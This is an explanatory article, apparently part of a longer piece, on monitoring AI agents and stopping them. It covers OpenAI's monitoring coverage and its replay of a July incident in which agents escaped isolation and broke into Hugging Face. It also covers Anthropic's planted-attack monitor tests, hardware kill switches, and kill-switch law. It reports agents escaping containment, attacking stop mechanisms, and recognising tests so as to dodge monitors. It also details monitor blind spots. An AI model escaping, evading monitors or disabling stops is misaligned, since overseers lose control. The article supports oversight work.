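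In March 2026 OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in October that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when METR began testing the company's system. OpenAI's figure covers only coding-agent traffic, so it excludes both those runs and the cybersecurity evaluation in which the July incident began.

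Even within one kind of traffic, the percentage of interactions monitored can be misleading. If 0.1% of 10 million interactions are unmonitored, that is 10,000 interactions. An agent has little chance to exploit them if they are scattered at random, but if they all come from one tool that fails to send its logs, any agent using that tool is completely unmonitored. A useful coverage report would therefore list the unmonitored systems and what agents can do in them, as well as the overall percentage.

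OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. By late October, according to Diario TI, it monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored all internal traffic from its coding agent Codex and most, but not all, workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This suggests that a lack of monitoring coverage was a large part of the original problem. The replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a future incident, because OpenAI improved them after studying this one, and recorded agents cannot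 change their behaviour in response to being watched.

### Finding a monitor that has gone silent

Operators can find out whether a quiet monitor still recognises misconduct by planting known cases. Anthropic did this with the automated monitoring that it described in its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives the results for 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten monitoring trials:

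| Result over ten trials | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Caught every time | 8 |
| Caught in some trials | 12 |
| Never caught | 20 |

Anthropic's overall catch rate of 50% therefore appears to count every attack that the monitoring caught at least once. In a single trial, the monitoring would have caught between 23% and 47% of attacks on average, depending on how often it caught the 12 attacks in the middle row.

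These results also suggest that repeated readings by one monitor do not amount to several monitors. If each trial had an independent 23% chance of catching each attack, only about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten trials, but 20 did. The monitor could not detect some attacks, and reading them again did not help. Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs predicts the same pattern when some inputs are much harder than others. Because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, the 50% that escaped every trial is not an estimate of how much ordinary misconduct the monitoring misses.

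OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (attacks by testers) among its own tests. In another replay, OpenAI ran its long-session monitor on a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. However, recorded incidents are biased because they include only misconduct that somebody eventually noticed.

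Audits of ordinary traffic can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant as a test. OpenAI, for example, sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to a second reviewer. If the first screen misses a certain kind of misconduct 60 times, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, compared with 5% for a single event. The reviewer must also recognise the misconduct, which is less likely if the two models share a blind spot.

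Planted cases can serve as a proof test if operators use them on a schedule. If a healthy monitor catches a certain planted case 95% of the time and staff plant one every hour, an alarm triggered by a single miss would sound falsely more than once a day. An alarm triggered by three misses in a row would sound falsely about once a year, provided the misses are independent, and would detect a failed monitor within about three hours.

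A full test would start a harmless job, plant the misconduct and follow the stop order through to the engine. The last step should be to check that the engine refused the job's requests, because a record of the stop order shows only that it was issued. Testing the monitor alone would have missed the September failure, in which the alert arrived but no automatic stop followed.

Heartbeats cover the hours between such tests, and they are more informative if they include a count of the work done. If the engines record 52,000 responses for a job and the monitor reports reading 48,000, then 4,000 are missing. The two counts have to come from separate records, because if both come from the monitor's log, a response that never entered the log is missing from both.

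Operators can also compare the list of registered jobs with actual machine use. If registered jobs account for 9,400 processors but 10,000 are busy, the other 600 may be running an unregistered job, or the list may be out of date. OpenAI's searches for engines without Control Room look for a similar discrepancy. Power meters would give a cruder comparison that does not rely on the cluster's own records, which an agent with administrator access might change. However, meters accurate to 1% would not reveal an unregistered job on 50 of the 10,000 processors.

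Planted cases go out of date as models improve, unlike the test voltage that reactor technicians can use for decades. *How we measure alignment*, another OpenAI post, warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The post also reports that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness of a test does not always make a model look better than it is. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, which means the tests remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

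A monitor needs to be tested again with each new model, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. The new model may hide its misconduct better, write down less of its reasoning, or recognise a staged test and avoid the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

Outside testers can find gaps that a company's own list of cases misses. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has patched some of them.

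### Stops built into hardware

Control Room and its monitors are all software. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants real-time kill switches built into the hardware of future AI infrastructure. The table compares hardware kill switches with two other ways to stop the machines.

| Stop | How it works | Status | What it can share with the software stop |
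|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut-off | A breaker removes power from the machines | Breakers are ordinary data-centre equipment | The monitors, and the network and logins used for remote control |
| Chip-level stop | A circuit in the hardware blocks further work on command | Proposed | The monitors, the path of the command, and software built into the chip |
| Operating licence | A chip works only with a signed permit that expires unless someone renews it | Proposed | The monitors, and the service that decides on renewals |

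A breaker is simple and shares the least with the software, especially if a person operates it by hand. But it stops every job on the machines it feeds, and it may also switch off the monitors and erase evidence held in memory. It is therefore reasonable as a last resort but poorly suited to responding to a suspicious transcript.

A licence works much like the stored permissions in Control Room, except that it could last for days or months. A chip with a one-week licence might keep running for up to a week after the issuer decides to stop it. But if the licensing service failed for a few hours, few chips would stop. Refusing to renew licences could also stop chips outside the developer's buildings, which a local breaker cannot do. The issuer would need to guard its signing keys, since anyone who stole them could renew a licence that the issuer had refused to renew.

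None of these devices determines when to stop the AI, so they cannot make up for dangerous behaviour that the monitors miss. Suppose the monitors detect half of all dangerous behaviour and the software stop fails once in 1,000 orders. The whole system would fail to stop 50.05% of dangerous behaviour, and a perfect hardware backup would reduce this only to 50%. At Salem, by contrast, the stop order reached the breakers but they did not open, so the plant needed a second coil to open them.

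The case for hardware is stronger if an agent may attack the stop itself. An agent with administrator access might start an engine without the Control Room check, or change the engine's software. Failures of the software stop would then no longer be rare or random, but a breaker that ignores commands from the cluster would still work. A power cut-off that staff control through the same network and login service would lose much of this advantage.

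Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed their own kill switches, according to The Indian Express. Axios reports that "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's MuleSoft, targets the resources an agent needs to operate. A company that adds one of these products to an existing monitor should check which components the two share. For example, CrowdStrike's switch builds on the Falcon sensor, so a faulty Falcon update could disable both.

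### What the law demands

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a news report on the website of Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The department could then order the company to shut the model down. The bill was still in committee at the start of September 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

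The power to order a shutdown is effective only if someone first notices the incident and the company has a way to stop every copy of the model. Redundant monitors and proof tests must be in place before the order comes.

Outsiders also need evidence to judge whether such equipment works. The Next Web reports that Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions about its agents' intrusions and received a partial answer that did not include the logs. Those logs could help outsiders determine which activity the monitors covered and how long each response took.

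The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be designed so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. It lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to make these systems robust, but does not require it. Providers must test the systems before putting them on the market, but the Act sets no interval for later proof tests of the stop function.

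Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web notes that it is unsettled whether this duty covered the July incident, because OpenAI says the model behind the intrusion was an internal one that the company never placed on the market.
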